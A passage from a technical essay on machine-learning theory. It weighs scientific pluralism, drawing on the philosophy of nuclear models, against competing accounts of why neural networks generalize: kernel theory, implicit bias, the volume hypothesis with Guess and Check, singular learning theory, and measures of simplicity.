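Chang argues that science benefits both from tolerating several systems and from letting them interact. Scientists can't predict which line of research will succeed, so they should pursue several. They can also borrow from their opponents, as Antoine Lavoisier did when he built his oxygen theory partly on experiments by defenders of phlogiston, the substance that burning supposedly released. In learning theory, Vaintrob similarly uses λ̂, an estimate developed by singular learning theorists, to measure complexity, although he rejects their explanation of its value.

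### Perspectives on the atomic nucleus

Perspectivists hold that scientists can have knowledge of a real world, but only from limited standpoints. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* explains the philosopher Ronald Giere's comparison of scientific models to brain scans. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity. Both scan the same brain, and neither shows everything. Giere preferred to call a model similar to its target in certain respects rather than true, and he held that any claim to truth applies only within a perspective.

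This works well for scans, which show different properties. It is harder to apply to the atomic nucleus, which physicists describe with more than two dozen models, most of them incompatible. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, discusses these three among others:

| Model | Description of the nucleus | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid drop | A drop of incompressible fluid | Energy released by fission |
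| Shell | Protons and neutrons in concentric shells | The "magic numbers" 2, 8, 20, 28 and 50 |
| Cluster | Clumps with equal, even numbers of protons and neutrons | Formation of elements |

Philosophers call this the problem of inconsistent models. Realists usually infer from a model's success that it is at least roughly true, but a nucleus can't have incompatible properties. Margaret Morrison argued that perspectivism doesn't help. The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a classical object, but physicists know it is a quantum one. Saying the nucleus is classical "from the perspective of" the model only means that the model makes useful predictions, which is instrumentalism, the view that models are tools for calculation and not descriptions.

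Some philosophers accept instrumentalism, the view that models are tools for prediction and need not be true. Others say that each model is partly true, so the liquid drop model can be right about the energy of fission even though the nucleus is not a fluid. Helen Longino and others expect some inconsistent models to remain permanently, because the world is too complex or disorderly for a single account.

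Chakravartty's *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation* (2010) defends a different reply, based on dispositions. Salt dissolves in unsaturated water but not in saturated water. These facts don't conflict, because salt always has the disposition to dissolve in the right conditions. Two models may likewise describe how one system behaves in different conditions.

Massimi replies that the contradiction arises only if we read each model as describing the essential nature of its target. In her examples from particle physics, physicists instead use models to explore what might exist. They can learn from such a model even if experiments rule out every possibility it covers.

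Chakravartty's reply works for the 200-neuron network that keeps its features at one output scale and changes them at another, since the same architecture can do both under different conditions. It doesn't settle the dispute over λ̂, where two theories imply different values for the same network under the same conditions.

Like the liquid drop model, the kernel description of a finite network rests on a central assumption that theorists know is false. But they can sometimes calculate how much the error matters, so the claim of partial truth is easier to defend here than in nuclear physics. By Massimi's reply, kernel theory also deserves some credit for its failures. When Chizat and colleagues linearized standard image classifiers, accuracy fell sharply, which showed that fixed features probably don't account for those networks' success.

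### One test error from several theories

A simple case shows what integration would involve. Suppose a very wide network in the kernel regime learns to predict a number from an image. The correct number depends on a strong pattern, which contributes 1 to the variance of the answers, and a weak one, which contributes 0.04. The training labels contain random noise with variance σ² = 10.

The network's output starts at zero, and gradient descent runs in very small steps for a time t. If the patterns are uncorrelated and we ignore all others, the expected squared error on new images, beyond the unavoidable noise, is the sum over the two patterns of

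c² e^(−2vt) + (1 − e^(−vt))² σ²/n.

Here c² is the pattern's contribution, v is how strongly the kernel responds to it, and n is the number of training images. The first term is the part of the pattern that the network hasn't learned yet. The second term is noise that the network has fitted as if it were the pattern.

1. Kernel theory calculates v from the architecture. Let it be 1 for the strong pattern and 0.01 for the weak one.
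2. Implicit-bias theory describes what the optimizer learns first. At t = 30, gradient descent has learned almost all of the strong pattern but only 26% of the weak one.
3. Researchers have to measure c², σ² and n, because none of the five theories supplies these facts about the data.

| Training images | Error if training stops at t = 30 | Error if training runs to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
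| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.002 |

With 100 images, training to the end makes the network worse, because learning the weak pattern removes only 0.04 of error and adds 0.1 in noise. With 10,000 images, the same training cuts the error more than tenfold. Whether longer training helps therefore depends on the amount of data, so a mechanical rule that added separate contributions from the optimizer and the data would fail here. The formula is a small local unification in Mitchell's sense.

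Singular learning theory offers another way to calculate the right-hand column. A model with two adjustable coefficients has λ = 1, so the expected error with 100 images is λ/n = 0.01 nats, which equals a squared error of 0.20 at this noise level. The theory doesn't give the middle column, because λ/n doesn't depend on when training stops. Compression theory doesn't give any term in the sum, but a valid bound would help check the total.

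The parts fit together because the features are fixed. If the features changed during training, v would change too, and theorists could no longer calculate the architecture's part before considering the optimizer's. They would need mean-field theory instead of kernel theory.

A more general scheme has similar difficulties. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, compares a real model with an ideal one that has unlimited size, unlimited data and perfect training. Zhao divides the difference in error into three gaps, which are the changes from making training perfect, then size unlimited, then data unlimited. The gaps always add up to the total because each starts where the previous one ends, but they can be negative. In the example with 100 images, the training gap is 0.13 − 0.20 = −0.07.

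The gaps are also not fully defined for overparameterized networks. Every interpolating solution counts as perfect training, so we need implicit-bias theory to determine which one training reaches. Unlimited size could mean the kernel limit or the mean-field limit. And we can't simply use λ/n for the data gap, because singular learning theory keeps the model's size fixed while the data grow, whereas Zhao makes the size unlimited first.

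### Do machine-learning authors argue for pluralism?

In the monograph, Zhao calls the field "plural rather than unified by a single theorem", but doesn't treat this as a weakness, provided that theorists state what each theory explains, what it assumes and where it stops applying. This is mainly a description of the field in 2026. Zhao also writes that a complete theory must explain how the different answers interact, which is closer to Mitchell's integration than to Chang's case for keeping competitors. Zhao lists the transition between kernel-like training and feature learning in finite-width networks among the open problems, and the worked example also stops working at that transition.

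In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) cites Giere and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright to support treating theory as "partial and idealized". The paper mainly argues that machine-learning research should centre on ideas instead of benchmark scores or theorems. It doesn't argue that the field should keep several theories of learning.

It does, however, propose testing each idea by looking in realistic models for a "signature", a pattern that the idea predicts. If kernel theory applies, a network's predictions should follow those of its linearized version early in training. The match should be closer in wider networks and weaken as the features change. If gradient descent tends toward solutions that separate the classes widely, the suitably normalized margin between them should keep growing after the network has fitted every training example.

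### What would make a pluralist drop a theory?

Under Mitchell's version of pluralism, we can't excuse every unresolved dispute as healthy diversity, because explanations of a particular case compete. Mitchell (2023), in *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, also says that the accounts scientists accept must not contradict each other, since they all concern one world. By this standard, the dispute over λ̂ is an open question rather than a plurality worth preserving. Keeping both kernel and implicit-bias theory in the worked example is justified, because each contributes to the prediction. Without the account of what gradient descent learns first, we would have predicted an error of 0.20 instead of 0.13.

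Chang is more lenient. He recommends that scientists monitor every theory whose probability isn't negligible for "signs of life", meaning evidence that raises its probability. In principle, this lets them drop a theory once its probability is negligible. Suppose that a theory starts with a 5% chance of being right, and that ten independent experiments each give a result that is twice as likely if its only rival is right. Its chance falls to about 1 in 19,000, which most people would call negligible. But Chang also thinks it useful to keep even failing systems, as reminders of valuable aims that nobody has achieved. No experiment could count against keeping a theory for that reason. It is a good reason to go on teaching an old theory, but a weak one for funding new work on it when work on other theories needs the same researchers.

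A further complication is that much of learning theory consists of theorems. Experiments can't refute a theorem, but they can show that a network is too far from the theorem's assumptions for it to be useful. Such experiments have already weakened the case for kernel theory as an account of how standard image classifiers are trained. The evidence that language models change almost linearly during fine-tuning is a reason to keep using the theory for fine-tuning. If linearized models also failed to predict the results of fine-tuning, a pluralist of Mitchell's kind should stop using kernel theory to explain such networks, though it would remain a limiting case of mean-field theory.

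This would be a real test only if pluralists committed to a specific criterion beforehand. They might say that the linearized model should predict a fine-tuned model's test error to within one percentage point on at least eight of ten named tasks.

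## Does the optimizer or the parameter space select the solution?

An experiment can decide between two theories only where they predict different results. One such case is the question of why training ends at a solution that generalizes when so many others fit the same data. Implicit-bias theorists credit gradient descent, while supporters of the volume hypothesis credit the architecture. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalize well fill most of the parameter space that fits the data, so almost any method of finding a fit would end at one. Researchers test this by replacing gradient descent with a method that isn't biased toward any of the solutions and checking how well the results generalize.

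### What gradient descent prefers

Daniel Soudry and others proved the best-known implicit-bias theorem in 2018. It concerns a linear classifier, which predicts the label +1 if w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose that some w classifies every training example correctly, and that gradient descent minimizes the logistic loss

L(w) = Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−mᵢ)), where mᵢ = yᵢ w·xᵢ.

Doubling such a w doubles every mᵢ and lowers the loss without changing any prediction. The loss therefore has no minimum, and w keeps growing during training. Growing w along any direction that separates the two classes brings the loss as close to zero as we like, so the steps of gradient descent, rather than the loss alone, determine the direction of w.

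1. Each step adds to w a weighted sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, in which example i has a weight proportional to 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)).
2. As w grows, these weights shrink exponentially with mᵢ. The examples nearest the boundary between the classes soon supply almost the whole step.
3. If one of these examples is nearer than the others, it pulls harder, which moves the boundary away from it.
4. The boundary settles where the distance to the nearest example is as large as possible.

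That distance is the margin, so gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin classifier. The theorem holds for any starting point if the steps are small enough.

For example, with two training examples, (1, 0) labeled +1 and (0, −2) labeled −1, any w with two positive weights classifies both correctly. Under gradient descent, the first weight grows like ln t and the second like ½ ln t, so the direction of w approaches (1, ½). The boundary for (1, ½) is 0.89 from both examples, whereas the boundary for (1, 1) is 0.71 from the nearer one. Convergence is slow because the length of w grows like ln t. Doubling that length can require increasing the number of steps from a thousand to a million, long after the classifier has stopped making training errors.

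Other theorists have extended the max-margin result to some neural networks. For matrix factorization, which represents a matrix as a product of trainable matrices, Suriya Gunasekar and others (2017) and Sanjeev Arora and others (2019) found a bias towards low rank. A matrix has low rank if all its rows are combinations of a few of them. Theorems in this area often require special starting points. One guarantee for two-layer factorization requires starting weights with a variance of at most about k^(−13.5), where k is the width, which is 10⁻²⁷ for a width of 100.

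### Guess and Check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues argued that networks can generalize without any such bias. One of their methods, Guess and Check, draws all the weights at random until a draw fits every training example. The result is a sample from the prior restricted to weights that fit the data, which is a Bayesian posterior. In the two-example problem above, with a prior that treats all directions alike, Guess and Check would return every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often.

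Such a crude method can still come with a guarantee. Suppose that a random draw computes exactly the right function with probability p.

1. A function with a true error above ε fits n independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn).
2. Averaged over possible training sets, draws that are this bad but still fit therefore make up less than e^(−εn) of all draws.
3. Draws that fit make up at least p of all draws, because the right function always fits.
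4. Guess and Check therefore returns a bad function with a probability of at most e^(−εn)/p.

If we set this probability to δ and solve for ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

If a draw produces the right function with probability p = 2⁻²⁰, Guess and Check needs about a million draws on average, or fewer if other functions also fit. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the error is at most about (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/1,000 ≈ (13.9 + 3.0)/1,000, or 1.7%. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe this as choosing from an effective class of about 1/p functions, however many the network can express. In compression theory, the right function has a 20-bit description.

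The bound gives no such guarantee for random labels. With two possible labels, the probability that a draw fits 1,000 random labels is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ on average. If we use this as p, ln(1/p) is 693 and the bound is about 70%, higher than the 50% error expected from guessing.

The bound covers only Guess and Check. It shows that a learner with no preference among solutions can generalize if enough of the parameter space produces the right function, which tends to be the case for simple functions. Experiments are needed to determine whether gradient descent generalizes for the same reason.

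### Early comparisons

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with the posterior. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. They tested it on 100 images and treated each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings of those images as a separate function. They trained the network a million times from different starting weights and counted how often each labelling came up. Guess and Check would have taken far too long with 10,000 training images, so they estimated its results from a Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide random network.

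The two distributions were very similar. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability in both, and the two estimates for a labelling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process, so SGD had no advantage here.

Mingard and colleagues also tested the kernel-theory prediction, which describes gradient descent with tiny steps. Its average error was similar, at 1.69%, but it never produced labellings that together made up about a third of SGD's results. It is surprising that a theory of gradient descent did not match SGD better than a Bayesian posterior did. They suspected the tiny steps were responsible.

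The agreement between SGD and the posterior may mean less than it seems. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a labelling was roughly a product of the error rates on single images. The match therefore largely shows that both methods tended to misclassify the same images, which two accurate classifiers might do for different reasons. Pakman and colleagues add that the infinite-width estimate doesn't directly apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues themselves cite work by Wenzel and others, who sampled finite networks and found larger differences.

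Chiang and colleagues reported that, with finite networks and small training sets, Guess and Check and other gradient-free methods were about as accurate as SGD. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of this result to the starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny as soon as the network fits the data. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops with a small margin. Guess and Check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of these networks doesn't change their predictions.

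Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With large starting weights, SGD classified 83.6% of test images correctly, compared with 82.8% for Guess and Check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. When they started SGD from weights that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted every training image, test accuracy improved in almost every case. So in this setting, the best solutions made up only a small part of the space of weights that fit the training images.

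Widening the networks improved SGD but made little difference to Guess and Check, so Peleg and Hein attributed the benefit of width to the optimizer. Extra layers made Guess and Check worse and SGD worse or no better, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. Their training sets had at most 32 images, because the number of draws Guess and Check needs rises steeply with each added image. A random function would match 32 binary labels about once in 4 billion draws.

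### Width, depth and the prior

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) gave the first proof that Guess and Check can do worse than gradient descent. The task is to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, by writing it as a product of trainable matrices. As the trainable matrices get wider, Guess and Check gets worse, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This happens because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices are almost independent, so fitting the measurements gives almost no information about the rest of the matrix.

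Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the true matrix has rank one, almost every draw that fits the measurements is close to it. In this case, the probability of failure falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth. Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements showed both trends.

Peleg and Hein had found that width made little difference to Guess and Check and that depth harmed it. The disagreement about depth may come from the task, since Alexander and colleagues chose as their target the kind of matrix that deep products favour.

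The width theorem is also compatible with Mingard and colleagues' result, although both involve very wide random networks that act like Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts a new output from the outputs for similar inputs, such as two images of a 7. In the matrix task, each column of the matrix corresponds to an input at right angles to all the others, and under the theorem's assumptions the outputs for such inputs are unrelated. The effect of width also depends on the prior. Alexander and colleagues scale the random weights as in the kernel limit, whereas Vaintrob and Hänni's Bayesian learner uses mean-field scaling and can learn parity tasks even at infinite width. Width therefore harms Bayesian learning with this combination of task and prior, but not in general.

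### More training data

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the conflicting experiments had used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images. E. Yang and others (2026) used methods from molecular dynamics and much larger training sets, and found that typical solutions often generalized at least as well as those found by SGD.

Pakman and colleagues studied the sizes in between using networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Even the smallest had 75,958 weights, too many to check every setting, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time, favouring combinations with low current estimates. Each visit raises the estimate for that combination. Once the visits are spread evenly across combinations, the estimates are roughly right. The longest run took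 645 hours.

The table shows the test accuracy of the smallest network on MNIST, with the most common accuracy among all fitting settings under "Random sampling".

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of test errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally diminishes as the data grow. The gap in accuracy does shrink, but it is still 13.5 percentage points at 600 images, and it has to close eventually if both methods approach 100%. The ratio of their errors grew on MNIST, although it fell from 1.7 to 1.4 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The MNIST ratio also fell, from 1.6 to 1.4, when they used SGD with small batches instead of the full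 training set at each step. In a deeper network, the MNIST accuracy gap between random sampling and full-batch gradient descent widened from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600, though the accuracy of gradient descent varied a lot between runs.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a guarantee for ordinary continuous weights. They draw a network of width W and depth D uniformly from all the weight settings that fit the data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the error is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms. Roughly, the large network can copy the small one by using w neurons in each layer. Only the weights leading into those neurons, about wWD of them, have to be right, and the others can take almost any value. Networks that contain a copy therefore fill a large volume. The factor d allows for small errors in the weights, which can grow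 from layer to layer.

Suppose a network of width 10 and depth 3 explains the data, and the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10. Ignoring constants, the guarantee requires well over 300,000 examples, although the large network has about 9 million weights. Doubling the large network's width, W, doubles the number of examples required, which is consistent with Alexander and colleagues' finding that width can harm Guess and Check. Madhow and Wang also allow for a share ε of wrong labels. The bound is then of order Wε, so at a width of 1,000 it is useful only if far fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. Their theorem shows that a network can generalize without an optimizer biased toward good solutions, but it doesn't compare random solutions with the ones gradient descent finds.

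### When noisy gradient descent samples the posterior

If SGD itself sampled the posterior, volume would determine where it ends. Langevin dynamics, the noisy form of gradient descent that Rubin and colleagues used, can sample it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η[∇L(θₜ) + γθₜ] + √(2Tη) ξₜ

Here γ is the strength of the weight decay, T (the temperature) sets the noise level, and ξₜ is fresh Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. As *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) explains, if the step size η goes to zero and the training time to infinity, the probability of ending at θ becomes proportional to

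e^(−[L(θ) + ½γ‖θ‖²]/T).

This is a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior. Larger steps distort the distribution, and ordinary SGD differs in other ways as well.

SGD estimates the gradient from a few examples, which adds noise whose strength depends on the direction and the current weights. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would match Langevin dynamics if this noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. Suppose a valley curves 100 times as steeply in one direction as in another, and the noise is stronger in proportion to the curvature. The posterior is then ten times as wide in the flatter direction, but SGD spreads equally far in both, so it doesn't weight the valley by its volume. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate and well-chosen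 settings can approximate a posterior around one optimum, but this doesn't explain which of several distant optima SGD reaches.

Training time is a further obstacle. In *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022), Langevin dynamics took between 100,000 and a million steps to reach equilibrium. The time needed to cross a barrier between two minima grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by T. At T = 0.001, raising a barrier from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies the waiting time by about 22,000. *The role of a layer in deep neural networks* (2019) acknowledges that moving between minima can take far longer than an ordinary training run, but argues that in very wide networks a few epochs of averaging are enough to get the posterior's predictions right.

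The order in which we take the limits can matter too. If we wait forever and then reduce the noise to zero, the network ends in the valley with the highest posterior probability, but if we remove the noise first, it stays in whichever valley it enters. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, a study of small attention networks that learned to copy the previous item in a sequence. Their Bayesian theory closely matched networks trained with Adam, a popular variant of SGD. But with one of the two types of attention, some Adam runs got stuck in worse minima. The comparison left these runs out, so the posterior described where the successful runs ended, not how many runs succeeded.

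Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied training after a network reaches zero training loss. Gradient descent without noise would stop there, but Langevin dynamics keeps moving among the zero-loss solutions. Larsson's analysis suggests that it drifts towards those with a lower learning coefficient λ.

A loss of x⁴y², for example, is zero along both axes, but λ is 1/2 on the x-axis and 1/4 on the y-axis. Around the x-axis, the loss stays below a small value c as long as |y| is less than √c/x². This low-loss channel widens towards the origin, so random motion carries the network towards the origin. The average pull is 2/x, so it grows from 2 at a distance of 1 to 20 at a distance of 0.1. Once the network reaches the y-axis, it stays there.

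This mechanism could make an optimizer favour large volumes, and it bears on Levine's open question of whether the geometry of the loss predicts what gradient descent selects. However, Larsson hasn't proved that the real process converges to the one he describes. His analysis also assumes equal noise in every direction and excludes ReLU networks because their loss isn't smooth enough.

### Two contributions, two theories

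Pakman and colleagues conclude that architecture and optimization are "complementary mechanisms" whose relative importance depends on the size of the dataset. Their results support the claim that the two are complementary. Guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time. With 600 images, random sampling reached 75.0% accuracy and gradient descent reached 88.5%. We need the architecture to explain why random sampling did so much better than guessing, and the optimizer to explain the further improvement from gradient descent.

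In their strong forms, the volume hypothesis and the implicit-bias theory are rivals, because they make incompatible claims about how well typical fits generalize in the same networks. The strong volume hypothesis implies that typical fits generalize about as well as the ones SGD finds. A strong implicit-bias theory implies that typical fits generalize badly, so only the optimizer can explain success. At 600 MNIST images, both look wrong. The volume hypothesis leaves the 13.5-point gap unexplained, and the implicit-bias theory doesn't explain why random sampling does so much better than guessing. The evidence is consistent with the weaker claim that both the architecture and the optimizer contribute. The max-margin theorem is still true, but it doesn't establish how much the optimizer contributes in a given network.

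The second part of the conclusion is less certain because it rests on three dataset sizes and on measuring the gap in percentage points. Peleg and Hein also found that widening a network helped SGD but not Guess and Check, so the optimizer's contribution depends on the architecture as well as the data.

The volume hypothesis may be better at explaining why SGD avoids terrible solutions than why it finds the best ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) discusses experiments with "poisoned" solutions, which researchers obtained by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set. The hypothesis can explain why ordinary training never reaches these solutions. But Pakman and colleagues object to treating volume as a basic explanation, because whether a solution generalizes well depends on the test data as well as on the network and the training set. They regard the large volume of good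 solutions as a consequence of the architecture's bias towards simple functions.

None of these studies compares SGD with the posterior for a modern network with continuous weights and its full training set. Guess and Check can't make this comparison, because finding a solution with a 20,000-bit description would take about 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ draws. Researchers could instead run Langevin dynamics from two starting points that both fit the data, an ordinary SGD solution and a poisoned one. If the two runs settled at different test errors, they would not both have reached equilibrium, so they couldn't be used for the comparison. If both settled at SGD's test error and made the same mistakes as SGD on individual examples, that would be strong evidence for the volume hypothesis. If both settled at a higher error, the difference would measure how much the optimizer itself lowers test error.

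## Which kind of simplicity do trained networks favour?

According to most theories of learning, networks favour simple solutions, whether because of the optimizer or the architecture. But the theories use different measures of simplicity, and a solution that is simple by one measure can be complicated by another.

### The main measures

| Measure | What it counts | What it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
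| Parameter norm | The length of the list of weights, taken as a vector | A parameter setting |
| Rank | How many rows of a matrix are independent | A weight matrix, or the whole function if it is linear |
| Frequency | How quickly the output changes with the input (low frequency means smooth) | A function |
| Kolmogorov complexity | The length of the shortest program that computes it | A function |
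| Circuit size | The fewest logic gates that compute it | A function |
| Learning coefficient λ | How fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks | A parameter setting or a true distribution, within a given model |
| Divergence from the prior (KL) | How far learning has moved the weights' distribution | A distribution over parameters |

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use stand-ins such as Lempel–Ziv complexity. This measure counts the new patterns that appear as a string is read from start to end, much as file-compression software does. A string of 128 alternating 0s and 1s contains very few, while a random string of the same length contains many.

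A measure computed from a network's parameters can take different values for the same function. A ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 has a norm of about 1.4. If we multiply the first weight by 10 and divide the second by 10, the neuron computes the same function, but its norm is now about 10. The path norm is the same in both cases because it multiplies the weights along each route through the network before adding up the products. λ can also differ between settings that compute the same function. A model that outputs u²v outputs zero whenever u or v is zero, but λ is 1/4 if only u is zero and 1/2 if only v is zero.

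Measures of a function's simplicity can also disagree with each other. The parity of 20 inputs (whether an odd number of them are 1) has a short program and needs only 19 gates, but it has the highest possible frequency because changing any one input flips the answer. A function can even have low Kolmogorov complexity and need the largest circuit. An example is the first function of 20 inputs, in alphabetical order of their output tables, that needs a circuit of the maximum size. A short program could find it by brute force. But a function with a small circuit can't have high Kolmogorov complexity, because a list of its gates is itself a description. About 800 bits are enough to list 50 gates on 20 inputs, whereas the full output table takes about a million.

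### The same functions with different parameters

Two small models show how much the parameterization matters:

f(x) = a + bx⁴ and f(x) = a + (1 − b³)x⁴

Both can express the same functions. Suppose the only training example is f(1) = 1. Then f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit it.

| Measure | Constant 1 | x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared slope between −1 and 1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Norm in the first model | 1 | 1 |
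| Norm in the second model | 1.4 | 0 |
| λ in the first model | 1 | 1 |
| λ in the second model | 1 | 2/3 |

In the second model, x⁴ corresponds to a = b = 0. The squared distance from it behaves like a² + b⁶, so λ is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Ignoring constant factors, the prior volume of parameters whose squared distance from x⁴ is below 0.0001 is 0.0001^(2/3), or about 0.002. For the constant function, it is 0.0001. A Bayesian learner using the second model therefore starts with about 20 times as much weight near x⁴ as near the constant function, although most people would call the constant function simpler.

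### Skalse's objection

Joar Skalse meant the 15-parameter polynomial learner in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* to have the same property. Its constant term is one parameter, its coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse thinks a complicated polynomial stays unchanged along more directions in parameter space than a simple one does, and so has the lower λ.

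His example does not quite work. Each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ whether it is zero or not, so every polynomial has λ = 5/2 once the data determine all five coefficients. The multiplicity, a smaller correction, is 11 for the constant 1 and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. But the two-parameter model above has the property he wanted, so his argument doesn't depend on the details of this example.

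1. How well a learner generalizes from limited data depends on its inductive bias, meaning which of the fitting functions it prefers.
2. For a Bayesian learner, this bias comes from the prior over parameters and from the map that turns parameters into functions.
3. Watanabe's general theorems hold for almost any prior and any smooth map, including maps that favour bad functions.
4. A preference for low λ therefore explains good generalization only if the architecture already gives low λ to functions that suit real data.

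Skalse calls the theory's result on generalization "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees a low expected error only relative to the learner's implicit prior. He also objects to studying generalization in the limit of unlimited data, since classical theory already explains why learners generalize there.

He does not object to modelling SGD as a Bayesian learner, and his own explanation, a version of the volume hypothesis, relies on the same approximation. He argues that random weights produce a given function with a probability of very roughly 2^(−K), where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and this account does not need λ.

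### Replies from defenders

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, was not sure which polynomial in the example had the lower λ, but he readily agreed that someone could build a model in which the simpler function has the higher λ. He said λ was never meant to measure the complexity of a function itself. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a function from scratch, whereas λ measures the information needed to refine a nearly correct parameter within a particular model. Skalse answered that this was his point, because λ alone then can't tell us which functions a network favours.

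Murfet also argued that the theory makes progress because it reduces the question of why networks have low error on natural data to why natural data give them a low λ (and a low value of a second quantity, the singular fluctuation). Skalse accepted that this reduction is relevant and non-trivial, but expected to learn more by studying the map from parameters to functions directly.

A third participant, who had written introductory posts on the theory, called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to correlate reasonably well in practice. Skalse also expected them to correlate, but he objected that this correlation is an additional assumption and that it provides most of the explanation.

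Another defender compared λ to the rule that light takes the locally fastest route through a material. The rule makes useful predictions even though the fastest route need not be the "simplest" one. This defender also noted that Skalse's own explanation is close to the definition of λ, since both concern how much of the parameter space computes, or nearly computes, a given function.

Skalse seems right that low λ is not enough, but his alternative needs a similar assumption. A preference for functions with short descriptions helps only if the tasks people care about have short descriptions. Both accounts require the architecture to suit the data, and they differ in how they describe the match.

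### When the norm grows and the rank falls

Implicit-bias theorists disagreed among themselves about which measure training minimizes. In matrix factorization, some expected gradient descent to find the solution with the smallest norm, as it does in linear regression, while others expected the lowest rank. Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen proved in 2020 that training does not always minimize a norm, because in some natural problems it drives every norm towards infinity.

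A 2 × 2 matrix is enough to show this. The top right and bottom left entries are given as 1 and the bottom right as 0, and the learner has to fill in the top left. Putting 0 there would give the smallest norm.

1. The learner represents the matrix as a product of trainable square matrices. With very small steps from a suitable start, training never changes the sign of the product's determinant. This sign is positive for about half of random starts.
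2. A positive determinant means that top left × bottom right is greater than top right × bottom left.
3. Once the three known entries are within 0.01 of their targets, the right-hand side is at least 0.98 and the bottom right entry is at most 0.01. The top left entry must therefore be at least 98.
4. At a tolerance of 0.001 it must be at least 998, so it grows without limit as the loss approaches zero.

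Meanwhile the matrix comes closer to having rank one. Both singular values are 1 when the top left entry is 0, but they are about 100 and 0.01 when it is 100. Razin and Cohen suggested that training is better described as minimizing rank, and reported experiments in which this extended to a class of nonlinear networks.

The two theories really do conflict, because they predict different entries for the same matrix under the same training. This conflict does not affect the max-margin theorem for linear classifiers, which concerns only the direction of the weights, whereas the targets in the matrix problem fix the scale.

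### What happens when the preference for simple functions is weaker

Skalse's explanation is easier to test if researchers can adjust the architecture's bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by using networks with the tanh nonlinearity, in which larger random starting weights make the network's typical functions more complicated. Their 2023 preprint describes the experiments in detail.

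The networks had ten layers of 40 neurons and learned functions from seven binary inputs to one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers drew 100 million sets of random weights, measured the Lempel–Ziv complexity K of each resulting function, and repeated this for weights with standard deviations from 1 to 8.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so each function's prior probability must be close to 2^(−K) to cancel that growth. A milder preference for simple functions is not enough. If the prior were proportional to 2^(−0.8K), for example, a function with K = 20 would be about 10²⁴ times as likely as one with K = 120. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions at K = 120, so together they would be about a million times as likely as all the functions at K = 20.

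With a standard deviation of 1, the networks came close to this, and the prior was almost flat across levels of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complicated functions together had most of the probability.

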